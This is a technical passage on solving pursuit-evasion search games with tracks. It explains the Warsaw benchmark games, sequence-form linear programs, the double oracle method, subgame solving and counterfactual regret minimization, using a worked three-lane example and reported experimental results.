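For rewards between 1 and 2, the threshold lies between 1/2 and 1/3. A defender who keeps $p$ below the threshold deters the attempt and gets a draw. Under the payoffs of Marchesi and colleagues, deterrence is impossible because the evader prefers even an attempt with no chance of success to waiting. The defender's scores in the two versions therefore measure different things, even on the same graph.

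The Warsaw Search Games come from a group at the Warsaw University of Technology. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2019) used 90 of them in *A Generic Metaheuristic Approach to Sequential Security Games* to test a solver that evolves a population of defender strategies. The 90 games combine three graphs, three game lengths and ten random sets of rewards. In these games, the evader erases its tracks by staying in a node for at least two consecutive time steps, so there is no separate slow move.

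### Related games without tracks

Graph Pursuit replaces tracks with sight. The evader and the defender's two units start at fixed nodes, and each player sees everything within distance 2 of its own pieces, so the defender can see where the evader is now rather than where it was. The evader can see the defender's units too, so it needs a plan for reacting to what it sees, whereas in the track-leaving game its plan is just a route. The defender's units must move every round, so they can't wait in ambush. A unit can catch the evader by meeting it on a node, which is the only way in the track-leaving game, or by crossing the same edge in the opposite direction.

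Karwowski and Mańdziuk designed Warehouse Games in *A Monte Carlo Tree Search approach to finding efficient patrolling schemes*. An evader tries to steal or destroy valuables in a building, represented by a graph of its rooms and corridors. The defender has a single unit, which can go anywhere. Both players start at fixed nodes and learn nothing until the evader reaches a target or is caught, or time runs out. Each node has its own payoffs. A set of 25 of these games is close to zero-sum, with an average correlation of −0.82 between the two players' payoffs. The Warsaw group later generated a set with more varied payoffs, where the average correlation is −0.57.

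FlipIt, the usual companion test, models an attack on a computer network. The defender initially controls every node of a directed graph. In each round, each player chooses a node and gives up points to try to take it over, or "flip" it. A flip works only if the player controls a node with an edge leading to the target, or if the target is one of the network's public entry nodes. It also fails if the target's current owner chooses the same node in that round. After every round, each player gains points for every node they control.

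For example, suppose an entry node worth 1 per round leads to a server worth 4 per round, and each flip costs 1. The attacker flips the entry node in round 1 and the server in rounds 2 and 3. If the defender leaves both nodes alone, the attacker earns 3 from the entry node and 8 from the server, minus 3 for the flips, for a total of 8. If the defender flips the entry node in round 1, all three of the attacker's flips fail and the attacker ends with −3.

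In Żychowski and Mańdziuk's variant, the players don't learn whether their flips worked, so each must choose its whole list of flips in advance. FlipIt mainly tests how a solver handles payoffs that accumulate and players who can act in distant parts of a graph without travelling there.

### The restricted Warsaw encoding

A pure strategy in Warehouse Games, or in this variant of FlipIt, is a list of nodes. A list is not enough in Search Games because a unit may find tracks on its way. Żychowski and Mańdziuk therefore give each unit $u$ a default route $\mathcal{L}^u_\emptyset$ and a reaction route $\mathcal{L}^u_{vt}$ for every node $v$ and time step $t$ at which it may find tracks. The unit follows its default route until it first finds tracks, then follows the matching reaction route for the rest of the game.

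If the defender has perfect recall, a unit that has found tracks can change direction again when it later finds a second set or a node without any. In six turns, one unit can see up to $2^6 = 64$ different patterns of tracks and clean nodes. The Warsaw encoding distinguishes only seven cases, namely a first discovery in one of the six turns or no discovery.

The encoding may also prevent the units from coordinating. Żychowski and Mańdziuk describe each unit's reaction as a response to tracks that unit found. On this reading, unit 2 in the example above could not respond when unit 1 found tracks in A1. The Warsaw group's own rules, in *Games description*, may allow this, because they have the defender switch routes at the first discovery without specifying which unit must make it.

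The restriction matters when comparing scores with those of exact solvers. Let $V$ be the defender's best possible payoff in the full game, $V_W$ the best payoff that the encoding allows, and $v$ the payoff of the strategy that the solver finds. Every strategy in the encoding is also legal in the full game, so $v \le V_W \le V$, and the shortfall has two parts:

$$V - v = (V - V_W) + (V_W - v).$$

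The first part comes from the encoding, and the second comes from the solver's failure to find the best strategy within that encoding. The score $v$ is not inflated, because the evader's plans are routes and the solver checks all of them to find the best response.

Żychowski and Mańdziuk compare $v$ with $V$, which they obtain from exact methods. The two are equal in 28 of the 60 Search Games with known optima, so in those games the encoding did not lower the defender's payoff. In the other 32, the comparison alone can't show how much of the shortfall comes from the encoding and how much from the search. They attribute it to the large number of strategies to search, and larger populations did find the optimum more often. This supports their explanation for the games where the extra search succeeded, but in the rest the optimum may lie outside the encoding. Computing $V_W$ exactly would show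 whether it does.

The encoding also affects speed comparisons. An exact method must account for every reaction available to a defender with perfect recall, while the evolutionary solver searches a smaller set of plans. It may therefore run faster partly because it is solving an easier problem.

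## How tracks shape what each side knows, and why the tree grows

In the full search game, the defender has far too many possible plans for reacting to tracks to list them all. A three-lane version is small enough to work through by hand but still has most of the features that make the full game hard.

### Three lanes and one look

The evader enters one of three lanes and cannot switch. It leaves tracks at the first node of its lane and then heads for the exit. The defender looks at the first node of one lane, sees whether there are tracks, and then blocks one exit. The evader doesn't learn where the defender looked. The payoff is 1 for a capture and 0 for an escape, so the value of the game is the probability of capture.

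The defender has seven information sets:

| What the defender has seen | Where the evader may be | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Lane 1, 2 or 3 | Look at 1, 2 or 3 |
| Tracks in lane 1 | Lane 1 | Block 1, 2 or 3 |
| No tracks in lane 1 | Lane 2 or 3 | Block 1, 2 or 3 |
| Tracks in lane 2 | Lane 2 | Block 1, 2 or 3 |
| No tracks in lane 2 | Lane 1 or 3 | Block 1, 2 or 3 |
| Tracks in lane 3 | Lane 3 | Block 1, 2 or 3 |
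| No tracks in lane 3 | Lane 1 or 2 | Block 1, 2 or 3 |

A pure strategy for the defender picks one of three choices at each of its seven information sets, so there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ of them. Most of the differences between them never matter. If the defender looks at lane 1, for example, it never uses its instructions for what to do after looking at lane 2 or 3. If we merge strategies that differ only at information sets the defender's own moves rule out, we get 27 reduced strategies, because the defender has three places to look and, for each, nine ways to respond to the two possible results.

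Solvers can avoid listing whole strategies by working with sequences. A sequence is the list of one player's own actions on the way from the root to a node of the tree. Blocking lane 2 after finding tracks in lane 1 and blocking lane 2 after finding none there count as different actions, because the defender takes them at different information sets. The defender therefore has 22 sequences: the empty one, three that consist of a look, and 18 that consist of a look and a block. The general formula, as given by von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, is

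$$|S_i| = 1 + \sum_{h \in H_i} |C_h|,$$

where $S_i$ is the set of player $i$'s sequences, $H_i$ is the set of its information sets, and $C_h$ is the set of choices at information set $h$. The evader has one information set with three choices, so it has only four sequences.

A player never has more sequences than the tree has nodes, but the number of reduced strategies can grow exponentially. In the test games of von Stengel and colleagues, a tree with $N$ nodes had on the order of $2^{\sqrt{N}}$ reduced strategies. With 10,000 nodes, that is about $10^{30}$, compared with at most 10,000 sequences.

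### The value of a look

Without tracks, this is the corridor game, with a value of 1/3. With tracks, the defender can look at a random lane, block that lane if it finds tracks, and otherwise block one of the other two at random. Whichever lane the evader takes, the probability of capture is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The defender cannot do better against an evader who picks each lane with equal probability, because any reduced strategy catches the evader in at most two lanes, the one where the defender looks and the one it blocks if it finds nothing. The value is therefore 2/3.

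In the corridor game, a camera fixed on the first corridor raised the value only to 1/2, because the evader could avoid that corridor. Here the evader doesn't know where the defender will look, so it has no safe route.

The argument extends to $n$ lanes and $k$ looks, with $k$ less than $n$. A pure plan can catch the evader in at most $k + 1$ lanes, the $k$ it checks and one more that it blocks if they are all clean. The defender can choose these lanes at random, so the value is

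$$V = \frac{k+1}{n}.$$

So a look is worth as much as an extra guard, but only because the evader can't switch lanes. In the previous section's play, the tracks in A1 showed that the evader was in B1, but it could still move to either of two nodes in column C.

The number of sequences grows much faster than the value. With six lanes and three looks, the value is again 2/3. If the defender never checks the same lane twice and stops looking once it finds tracks, it has 313 information sets and 1,813 sequences, while the evader has seven. The optimal plan is still easy to describe, but a general solver has to find it among all these possibilities.

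### Observations that depend on the opponent

The three-lane tree has the same nodes with or without tracks. The evader has three choices, and the defender has three places to look and three exits to block, so there are 27 leaves. Without tracks, the defender would have only four information sets and 13 sequences. Tracks divide each of the three information sets that follow a look into two.

*Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Horák and Bošanský, 2016) describes the case without tracks for a longer chase. The pursuer cannot see the evader before capture, so it has exactly one information set for each of its own sequences. When a unit can find tracks, the same route may lead to many information sets, one for each possible pattern of tracks and clean nodes.

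The evader's hidden moves determine which of these information sets the defender reaches. In poker, by contrast, chance deals the private cards with known probabilities, so a player can work out the probability of each opposing hand before the first bet. Both players see every bet, and the bets change these probabilities in a way that depends on the opponent's strategy. In the simplified poker game that Bošanský and colleagues used for comparison in 2014, all the hidden information came from chance.

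In the three-lane game, the defender has no such starting point. Suppose the evader chooses lanes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The defender finds tracks in lane 1 with probability $p_1$, and if it finds none, the odds between lanes 2 and 3 are $p_2$ to $p_3$. These probabilities are part of the evader's strategy, which the solver is still computing. Changing that strategy also changes how often the defender reaches each information set and what the defender should believe there.

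The difference also affects how many sequences each player has. In one version of the simplified poker game, both players had 210,937 sequences. In the search game, the evader learns almost nothing during play, so its sequences are little more than routes, while the defender needs separate sequences for everything its units might find.

### Incompatible sequences

Many pairs of sequences in the search game cannot occur together. Suppose the defender's sequence is "look at lane 1, find tracks there, block lane 1", and the evader's is "enter lane 2". The defender will look at lane 1 and find nothing, so it will never reach the information set where it would block. Bošanský and colleagues call two sequences compatible if some node of the tree can be reached by playing exactly those actions.

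The defender has 18 complete sequences in the three-lane game and the evader has three, which makes 54 pairs. Only 27 are compatible, one for each leaf. Without tracks, the defender would have nine complete sequences and all 27 pairs would be compatible, so adding tracks doubles the number of pairs without adding any outcomes.

In the full game, sequences can also be incompatible because a capture ends play before either player can finish a longer plan. Tracks can make sequences incompatible in less obvious ways. On the test graph that proved hardest for the 2014 algorithm, once the first unit has found tracks in the top row, the second can catch the evader only in the top or middle row. Any defender sequence that begins with this discovery is incompatible with every evader route through the bottom row.

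Poker also has incompatible sequences. For example, a plan to call a raise is never used if the opponent folds. The mismatch is usually in the public betting, so a program can sort sequences by betting history and compare only those that match. In the search game, the program has to compute from the graph and both players' moves what each unit would have found.

This matters for any method that solves a small part of the game and then enlarges it. A table of payoffs for pairs of sequences has entries only for pairs that reach a leaf, and the rest count as zero. Suppose a capture scores 1 and an escape −1, as in the standard search game, and the small version contains only the two sequences above. The zero makes their combination look like a draw, although the three-lane game has no draws. The true result depends on what the defender does after finding no tracks, which the small version leaves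 out. In 2012 Bošanský and colleagues gave an example in which such a false zero leads an algorithm to the wrong solution, because the player who benefits from the zero has no reason to add the missing moves.

### How large the games become

The defender chooses a move for every unit, so each added unit multiplies the number of joint moves by the number of options that unit has. Two units with three options each give the defender nine joint moves. If the evader has five options, a single turn has 45 possible combinations of moves.

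This is close to the maximum of about 50 combinations per turn that Bošanský and colleagues report for the standard tests. Seven turns with 50 combinations each would give roughly $8 \times 10^{11}$ plays. The largest trees in their tests had about $10^{11}$ nodes, even though the graphs are small.

The number of sequences is more manageable, but it differs greatly between the two players. In 2012, Bošanský and colleagues counted 137,075 sequences for the defender and 264 for the evader in a seven-turn game on a small graph. They attribute the imbalance largely to the defender's second unit. In a seven-turn game with slow moves, tested in 2014, the defender had 273,099 sequences, and the reported percentages imply about 1,460 for the evader.

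The 2012 figures also give an upper bound of $137{,}075 \times 264$ nodes, or about 36 million, for that game's tree. This is because the game has no chance moves, so each pair of sequences leads to at most one node. The trees with $10^{11}$ nodes come from graphs with more connections.

Listing every pure strategy is infeasible even on the smaller graph. If each of the defender's information sets offered three choices, the defender's 137,075 sequences would correspond to about 45,700 information sets, and the number of pure strategies would have nearly 22,000 digits.

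These trees are not especially large by poker standards. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has $10^{13}$ decision points (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*) and is essentially solved, so the number of nodes is only part of the difficulty. Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of information sets by letting a player forget some of its observations, as in *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games*, but they then have to limit how much the forgetting weakens the player's strategy.

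### Why the game does not split into parts

A chess program can analyse a position without knowing how the players reached it. In principle, it can work backwards from the end of the game, as a solver can in cops and robbers. This method, called backward induction, solves a large game tree by breaking it into many small problems.

Backward induction only partly solves the three-lane game. If the defender finds tracks in a lane, it should block that lane. If it finds none in lane 1, the value of blocking lane 2 is the probability that the evader is there, which can't be determined from later parts of the tree.

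One could try to fill the gap with the evader's equilibrium strategy, which gives each lane probability 1/3. After a clean look at lane 1, lanes 2 and 3 are then equally likely, so blocking either is a best response. The same holds after a clean look at lane 2 or 3. Suppose the defender still looks at a random lane, but settles these ties as follows:

- no tracks in lane 1: block lane 2
- no tracks in lane 2: block lane 1
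- no tracks in lane 3: block lane 1

Each choice is optimal against the assumed evader. But an evader who knows this plan takes lane 3, where the defender catches it only by looking there first. The probability of capture falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so the defender loses the whole benefit of the tracks.

If the defender instead blocks lane 2 after a clean look at lane 1, lane 3 after a clean look at lane 2, and lane 1 after a clean look at lane 3, it catches the evader with probability 2/3 whichever lane the evader takes. Both plans block lane 2 after a clean look at lane 1, so whether that choice is right depends on what the defender would have done after looking at another lane.

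Brown and Sandholm call this kind of calculation unsafe subgame solving. It assumes both players have followed a previously computed strategy up to the current point and optimizes only what comes next. The result can be good in practice but is not guaranteed to be.

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) shows that the damage can grow with the size of the game. In its example, chance draws a number from 1 to $N$ and shows it to one player. Both players then choose heads or tails, and the uninformed player wins if the choices match. The number has no effect on the payoffs. Suppose the informed player's initial strategy picks heads slightly too often for every number. For any one number, switching to tails makes the overall strategy more balanced if the rest of the strategy stays fixed. But if the informed player makes this correction separately for every number,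 it always plays tails, and the uninformed player can win every time.

The trouble goes beyond badly broken ties. Suppose the defender can look only at lane 1 or 2 because the first node of lane 3 is out of reach. If it looks at lane 1 and finds no tracks, the remaining problem seems the same as before: the evader is in lane 2 or 3, and the defender must block one. Taken by itself, this is a guessing game in which the defender should block each lane with probability 1/2. But if it does this after looking at either lane without finding tracks, it catches an evader in lane 3 only half the time.

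The defender can still guarantee 2/3. It looks at lane 1 or lane 2 with equal probability and, if it finds no tracks, blocks lane 3 with probability 2/3 and the other unchecked lane with probability 1/3. Lane 3 needs the extra protection because the defender can never find tracks there. The correct probabilities for the final block therefore depend on which lanes the defender could have checked at the start.

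Brown and Sandholm show the same effect with a coin that only one player sees. That player can either sell the coin or make the opponent guess how it landed. On average, selling earns the player 50 cents if the coin landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. If the opponent guesses, the player loses a dollar when the guess is right and wins a dollar when it is wrong. The opponent should guess heads with probability 1/4. If the two sale values are swapped, that probability becomes 3/4, although the payoffs for guessing are unchanged.

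### What both players know

Poker programs can get around this problem because both players see the bets and the cards on the table, so they agree on where a subgame begins. In one safe method that Brown and Sandholm describe, a program first computes a rough strategy for the whole game. When it reaches a subgame, it solves that part again, but with each private hand the opponent may now choose to leave and collect what that hand could have earned against the rough strategy. These payoffs summarize the rest of the game in a manageable list of numbers, and the option to leave ensures that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one.

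For the method to work, a subgame that contains a node must also contain every node that either player could confuse with it, every node that either player could confuse with one of those, and so on. This includes nodes that a player could confuse while the other is to move. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (2018) handles that case with augmented information sets, which group nodes by a player's observations whether or not it is that player's turn.

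In the three-lane game, this process takes in all nine combinations of the evader's lane and the defender's look. Suppose the defender has found tracks in lane 1 and so knows where the evader is. The evader doesn't know where the defender looked, and it might have been lane 3. A defender who had looked there would have found nothing, and would have to consider that the evader might be in lane 2. An evader in lane 2 would in turn have to consider that the defender might have looked there. Such chains connect all nine combinations, so the smallest subgame after the look contains all of them.

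These links also explain why the defender cannot choose its response to each look separately. An evader in lane 3 cannot tell whether the defender has looked at lane 1 or lane 2, so the evader's chance of capture is an average over both cases.

In the full search game, the players share little information until the end beyond how many turns have passed and that nobody has won yet. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that a solver can always form a subgame from all the states with the same public information, though this may include more states than necessary. After turn three, that subgame would contain every possible unfinished play of three turns, so cutting the tree there would save little.

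These sets vary greatly in size between games. In two-player Texas hold'em, they contain at most about 1.6 million combinations of private cards, which fit easily in memory. In Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their own pieces can reach, they can contain $10^{18}$ positions (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025, *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*). Two positions that look unrelated may be connected by nine steps of reasoning about what one player thinks the other thinks.

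Their program, Obscuro, nevertheless plays Fog of War chess at a superhuman level. It leaves out positions that could matter only through longer chains of such reasoning. This usually works well, but an omitted position can affect the correct decision, so the method does not guarantee an equilibrium. A solver that must find an exact equilibrium of the search game can leave out part of the tree only if it proves that no player would gain by going there.

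## Exact equilibria of the zero-sum game

A solver can leave out part of a game tree if it can prove that neither player would gain by going there. The sequence-form double oracle, which Bošanský and colleagues developed between 2012 and 2014, proves this for the track-leaving game while solving only a small part of the game. It solves that part with a linear program that earlier exact methods applied to the whole game.

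### A linear program over sequences

Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel worked out the program in the 1990s. Its variables are the weights of a realization plan. The weight $r(\sigma)$ of a sequence is the product of the probabilities the player gives to the actions in it, and doesn't depend on the opponent's moves.

In the three-lane game, $L_1$ means looking at lane 1, $L_1TB_1$ means looking there, finding tracks and blocking lane 1, and $L_1CB_2$ means looking there, finding the lane clean (no tracks) and blocking lane 2. If the defender looks at lane 1 with probability 1/3 and, when it is clean, blocks lane 2 with probability 1/2, the weights are $r(L_1) = 1/3$ and $r(L_1CB_2) = 1/3 \cdot 1/2 = 1/6$.

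A list of weights describes a strategy only if it satisfies the flow constraints. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at every information set the weights of the possible continuations add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r(\emptyset) &= 1\\
r(L_1) + r(L_2) + r(L_3) &= r(\emptyset)\\
r(L_1TB_1) + r(L_1TB_2) + r(L_1TB_3) &= r(L_1)\\
r(L_1CB_1) + r(L_1CB_2) + r(L_1CB_3) &= r(L_1)
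\end{aligned}
$$

The rows for lanes 2 and 3 have the same form. The weight of $L_1$ passes in full to both information sets that follow it, because the defender doesn't choose whether it finds tracks and so needs a complete plan for each case. Dividing $r(L_1CB_2)$ by $r(L_1)$ gives the probability that the defender blocks lane 2 after looking at lane 1 and finding no tracks.

The remaining rows are the value constraints. Let $v$ be the capture probability that the defender can guarantee. It cannot be higher than the probability of catching the evader in any one lane, and each of those probabilities is a sum of weights:

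$$
\begin{aligned}
v &\le r(L_1TB_1) + r(L_2CB_1) + r(L_3CB_1)\\
v &\le r(L_1CB_2) + r(L_2TB_2) + r(L_3CB_2)\\
v &\le r(L_1CB_3) + r(L_2CB_3) + r(L_3TB_3)
\end{aligned}
$$

The program maximizes $v$ subject to these rows and to non-negative weights. It is linear because it never multiplies two weights. If the variables were the probabilities at each information set, the capture probability would contain products such as the probability of a look times the probability of a block, and linear programming would not apply.

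Adding the three value constraints and applying the flow constraints gives $3v \le 2$, which matches the upper limit of 2/3 found earlier.

An evader who moves several times needs a value variable for each of its information sets and a constraint for each of its sequences $\sigma$:

$$v_{I(\sigma)} - \sum_{I' \text{ after } \sigma} v_{I'} \;\le\; \sum_{\sigma_d} g(\sigma_d, \sigma)\, r(\sigma_d).$$

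Here $I(\sigma)$ is the information set where the evader takes the last action of $\sigma$, and the sum on the left covers the evader's next information sets after that action. $g(\sigma_d, \sigma)$ is the sum of the defender's payoffs at the leaves that the two sequences reach, each multiplied by the probability of the chance moves leading to it, or zero if they reach no leaf. In words, the defender's value at an information set is at most what each evader action there gives the defender, counting both the leaves reached before the evader acts again and the values of the information sets that follow.

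A second program of the same kind gives the evader's strategy. The size of both programs is proportional to the size of the game tree rather than to the number of pure strategies, so trees of moderate size can be solved. A tree with $10^{11}$ nodes is far too large for the memory of an ordinary computer.

### Growing a small game

An equilibrium may use only a few of the available sequences. The double oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced for games in table form, takes advantage of this. It solves a restricted game with a few strategies per player, then uses two best-response algorithms, the "oracles", to find each player's best response among all the strategies of the original game. It adds these responses to the restricted game and solves it again.

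One could apply the same method to the pure strategies of a game tree, but there may be exponentially many of them, so Bošanský and colleagues add sequences instead. Sequences are much smaller than pure strategies, but they leave two gaps.

A strategy for the restricted game contains no instructions for information sets outside that game. The algorithm therefore gives each player a default strategy for those sets. The default can be a rule that takes up no memory, such as always taking the first available action.

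Allowed sequences may also lead to a node where the player to move has no allowed action. The algorithm treats such a node as a temporary leaf, with the payoff that would result if that player followed the default strategy from there on and the opponent played a best response. The player to move could only do better by playing well, so the payoff is a pessimistic estimate for that player and an optimistic one for the opponent. The opponent therefore has a reason to reach the node, and the player to move has a reason to add a real continuation if a better one exists. The false zeros described in the previous section could hide such a continuation.

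The 2012 version of the method had no temporary leaves and instead added extra sequences until every reachable node had a continuation. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Double-oracle Algorithm for Computing an Exact Nash Equilibrium*, measured the effect of temporary leaves on graph G1 with seven turns and no slow moves. The time spent keeping the restricted game valid fell from 1,251 seconds to 1 second. The number of rounds rose from 77 to 110, but the number of allowed sequences fell from 2,064 to 765. Solving the full linear program took 278 seconds, so without temporary leaves the double oracle would have been slower than the method it was meant to replace.

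The best-response search goes through the original tree depth first, with the opponent's strategy fixed. At the opponent's nodes, it averages over the opponent's actions, skipping those with probability zero. At the searching player's information sets, it sums each action's value over all the nodes in the set, weighting each node by the opponent's contribution to the probability of reaching it, and picks the action with the highest total.

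The search visits the most likely nodes first, so it can often stop comparing actions early. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, one action leads the next best by 0.5, and the nodes still to be visited have a combined probability of 0.2. Those nodes can change the lead by at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the leading action must win, and the search follows only that action at the remaining nodes.

The obvious schedule is to compute a best response for both players in every round. Bošanský and colleagues also tried alternating between the players, and choosing the player whose best-response value is further from the value of the restricted game. A large difference means that this player still lacks useful sequences or that the bound is loose, and a new search helps in both cases.

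### Why it stops at an equilibrium

Let $V$ be the defender's value in the original game and $V'$ its value in the restricted one. Let $\overline{V}$ be what the defender earns with a best response to the evader's current strategy, and $\underline{V}$ what it earns when the evader best-responds to the defender's current strategy. Both searches cover the original game, so

$$\underline{V} \le V \le \overline{V}.$$

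The pessimistic payoffs at temporary leaves ensure that $V'$ lies between the same two bounds. If $\overline{V}$ is higher than $V'$, the defender's best response must take an action that the restricted game lacks at one of its nodes, so the restricted game grows in the next round. The same holds for the evader if $\underline{V}$ is lower than $V'$. The original game is finite, so the restricted game can grow only finitely many times. When neither player can improve, the two bounds and the values between them are equal, and the current strategies, completed by the defaults, are best responses to each other in the original game.

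Stopping the method early still gives a usable result, because the error in the value is at most the difference between the best upper and lower bounds found so far. In the worst case, the method adds every sequence and solves the full program.

### A run on the three-lane game

Suppose the default is always the first option. The evader takes lane 1, and the defender looks at lane 1 and then blocks it regardless of what it finds. The best-response search also breaks ties in favor of the earliest option, and both players run it in every round.

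| Round | Evader's strategy | Defender's strategy | Added | Bounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lane 1 (default) | Look at 1, block 1 (default) | Defender: look at 1, tracks, block 1. Evader: lane 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | Lane 2 | Look at 1, block 1 (default) | Defender: clean look at 1, block 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | Lane 2 | Look at 1, if clean block 2 | Evader: lane 3 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | Lane 3 | Look at 1, if clean block 2 | Defender: clean look at 1, block 3 | 0 to 1 |
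| 5 | Lanes 2 and 3, equal odds | Look at 1, if clean block 2 or 3, equal odds | Defender: look at 2, block 2 on tracks and 3 otherwise | 1/2 to 1 |
| 6 | Some mixture of lanes 2 and 3 | Look at 2, block 2 on tracks and 3 otherwise | Evader: lane 1 | 1/2 to 1 |
| 7 | All lanes, equal odds | Look at 1 with probability 2/3, at 2 with probability 1/3 | Nothing | 2/3 to 2/3 |

After round 1, the defender may block lane 1 after finding tracks there, but the evader may use only lane 2, so there are no tracks in lane 1 to find. The defender's sequence becomes playable only when the evader adds lane 1 in round 6. At this stage, the node after the defender's look is a temporary leaf with payoff 0, because the default block at lane 1 lets an evader in lane 2 escape. In round 2, the defender finds a better response and adds it.

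The evader ends up needing every lane, but the defender needs only eight of its 22 sequences and never looks at lane 3. With probability 2/3 it looks at lane 1 and, if it finds nothing, blocks lane 2 or lane 3 with equal probability. With probability 1/3 it looks at lane 2 and, if it finds nothing, blocks lane 3. This plan catches the evader with probability 2/3 in every lane. Looking at a random lane does equally well but uses 13 sequences. Solving the full program once would be quicker in a game this small. The method is worthwhile when it leaves out hundreds of thousands of sequences.

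### Regret minimization as the rival

The leading approximate method in 2014 was counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). It passes through the game tree again and again and adjusts the strategy at each information set separately. For an information set $I$ and action $a$ it computes

$$v(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, u_i(h,a),$$

where $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that the opponent and chance make the moves leading to node $h$, and $u_i(h,a)$ is the player's expected payoff from taking $a$ there and following the current strategies afterwards. The value is "counterfactual" because it leaves out the player's own probability of getting to $I$. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this keeps the updates from vanishing at information sets that the player rarely visits.

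An action's regret is the sum, over all passes so far, of $v(I,a)$ minus the value of the strategy used. In the next pass, the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. In a zero-sum game, the average of the strategies over all passes approaches an equilibrium.

In the three-lane game, suppose both players start by choosing among all their options with equal odds. When the defender looks at lane 1 and finds no tracks, blocking lane 2 or lane 3 is worth 1/3, blocking lane 1 is worth 0, and the current strategy is worth 2/9. The regrets for blocking lanes 2, 3 and 1 are therefore 1/9, 1/9 and −2/9, so from the second pass on the defender blocks lanes 2 and 3 with equal odds, which is optimal. If it finds tracks, it also blocks that lane from the second pass on. But the average strategy still includes the first pass, when the defender caught the evader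 only a third of the time. After $T$ passes the average strategy catches the evader with probability $2/3 - 1/(3T)$, which approaches the optimal 2/3 but never reaches it.

Convergence also slows in the later passes on larger games, and the slowdown is worse. In general, CFR guarantees only that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of passes, so ten times the accuracy may take a hundred times as long.

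### The experiments

In experiments in 2012, Bošanský and colleagues found that the first version of the double oracle was often slower than the full linear program on small instances, although it typically used less than 5% of the defender's sequences on larger ones. A version that restricted only the defender and included all the evader's routes from the start often did better, probably because the evader had few routes. Performance depended heavily on the best-response search. On one graph with slow moves and six turns, pruning and a sensible ordering of moves cut the search time from over 500 seconds to 3 seconds.

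For the 2014 comparison, Bošanský and colleagues wrote all the methods in general-purpose code that used no knowledge about patrolling. Each run had one processor thread and 10 GB of memory. On G1 with seven turns and slow moves, where the defender has 273,099 sequences, the results were as follows:

| Method | Time | Rounds | Evader sequences used | Defender sequences used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
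| Full linear program | 352 s | – | All | All |
| Double oracle, both players each round | 82 s | 187 | 252 (17.2%) | 711 (0.26%) |
| Double oracle, alternating | 54 s | 344 | 264 (18.1%) | 649 (0.24%) |
| Double oracle, player with the worse bound | 21 s | 209 | 193 (13.2%) | 692 (0.25%) |

The last schedule was the fastest here by a wide margin, but on average over all the search games it took 88% as long as the version that searches for both players in every round. On G1, it spent about three-quarters of its 21 seconds computing best responses and less than a tenth solving linear programs.

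The difference was greater on G2, a more densely connected graph with the largest trees. With six turns and slow moves, the full program took almost 100 seconds, while every version of the double oracle took less than 3 seconds. With seven turns, the full program ran out of memory, but the fastest double oracle finished in under 5 seconds.

CFR got close to equilibrium quickly and then slowed down. In a search game with a value of −0.3333, its error, measured as the sum of what both players could gain by changing strategy, was 0.0657 after 200 seconds and 0.0158 after an hour. The error after an hour was about 5% of the game's value, whereas the double oracle solved the same game exactly within minutes. Running CFR 18 times as long reduced its error by a factor of 4.2, almost exactly the square root of 18. At that rate, reducing the error by another factor of ten would take about a hundred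 hours. The comparison favoured CFR in one respect, since the program kept the whole tree in memory and the clock started only after it had built the tree.

The double oracle's larger gain was in memory. The game tree of phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's marks, has about $10^9$ nodes, and both CFR and the full program ran out of memory. The double oracle found an exact equilibrium in just under five hours, using less than 1% of each player's sequences. Trying stronger moves first reduced the time to two hours. This order improved both the search and the default strategy, which always plays the first move in the list.

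### Which games suit it

The double oracle took longer on G1 than on G2, although G2 has the bigger tree. Tree size determines the time for the full program, because the program represents the whole game. The time for the double oracle depends on how many rounds it needs and how long each search takes. Bošanský and colleagues attribute the difficulty of G1 to the limited compatibility of the players' sequences. This may be because each best response adds reactions that work against only some routes, so the defender needs new ones whenever the evader changes how often it takes each route. In 2012, too, the hardest graph for the double oracle was not the one with the most sequences. Much of the delay then came from repairing incompatible sequences, but in 2014 such repairs took only 2.5 of the 21 seconds on G1, so faster repairs had not removed the difficulty.

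The double oracle helped much less on simplified poker. In one large instance it took 183 seconds against 278 for the full program, making it about 1.5 times as fast, compared with 17 times on G1. On small variants with more cards, it was two to ten times slower than the full program in the 2013 tests of Bošanský and colleagues, because the restricted game grew to 44–65% of the full one.

The main reason is the larger support. A poker player needs a plan for every card they may hold, and most of those plans mix several bets. In one 2013 instance the equilibrium used 735 sequences for one player and 1,188 for the other, more than twice as many as the whole restricted game on G1 contained. Each round therefore requires solving a larger linear program, which took 60% of the time in the 183-second run. The absolute number of sequences is a better guide than the 2014 paper's estimate that the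 support is around 5% of all sequences in larger poker games, because the whole restricted game in this run contained less than 2% of them.

A small support is not enough to make the double oracle work well either. Making poker deeper by allowing more raises, or wider by allowing more bet sizes, reduced the support to about the same share of the sequences, yet the double oracle performed much better on the deeper games. Bošanský and colleagues suspect that long sequences help because one best response can add several actions at once, while a wide, shallow game needs a new round for each alternative. They could not say in advance which games would suit the method. Even in the deeper poker games, its clearest advantage was that it used less memory. Its running time hardly increased when the game allowed one more raise than the largest game the full program could solve.

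### How slow it can get

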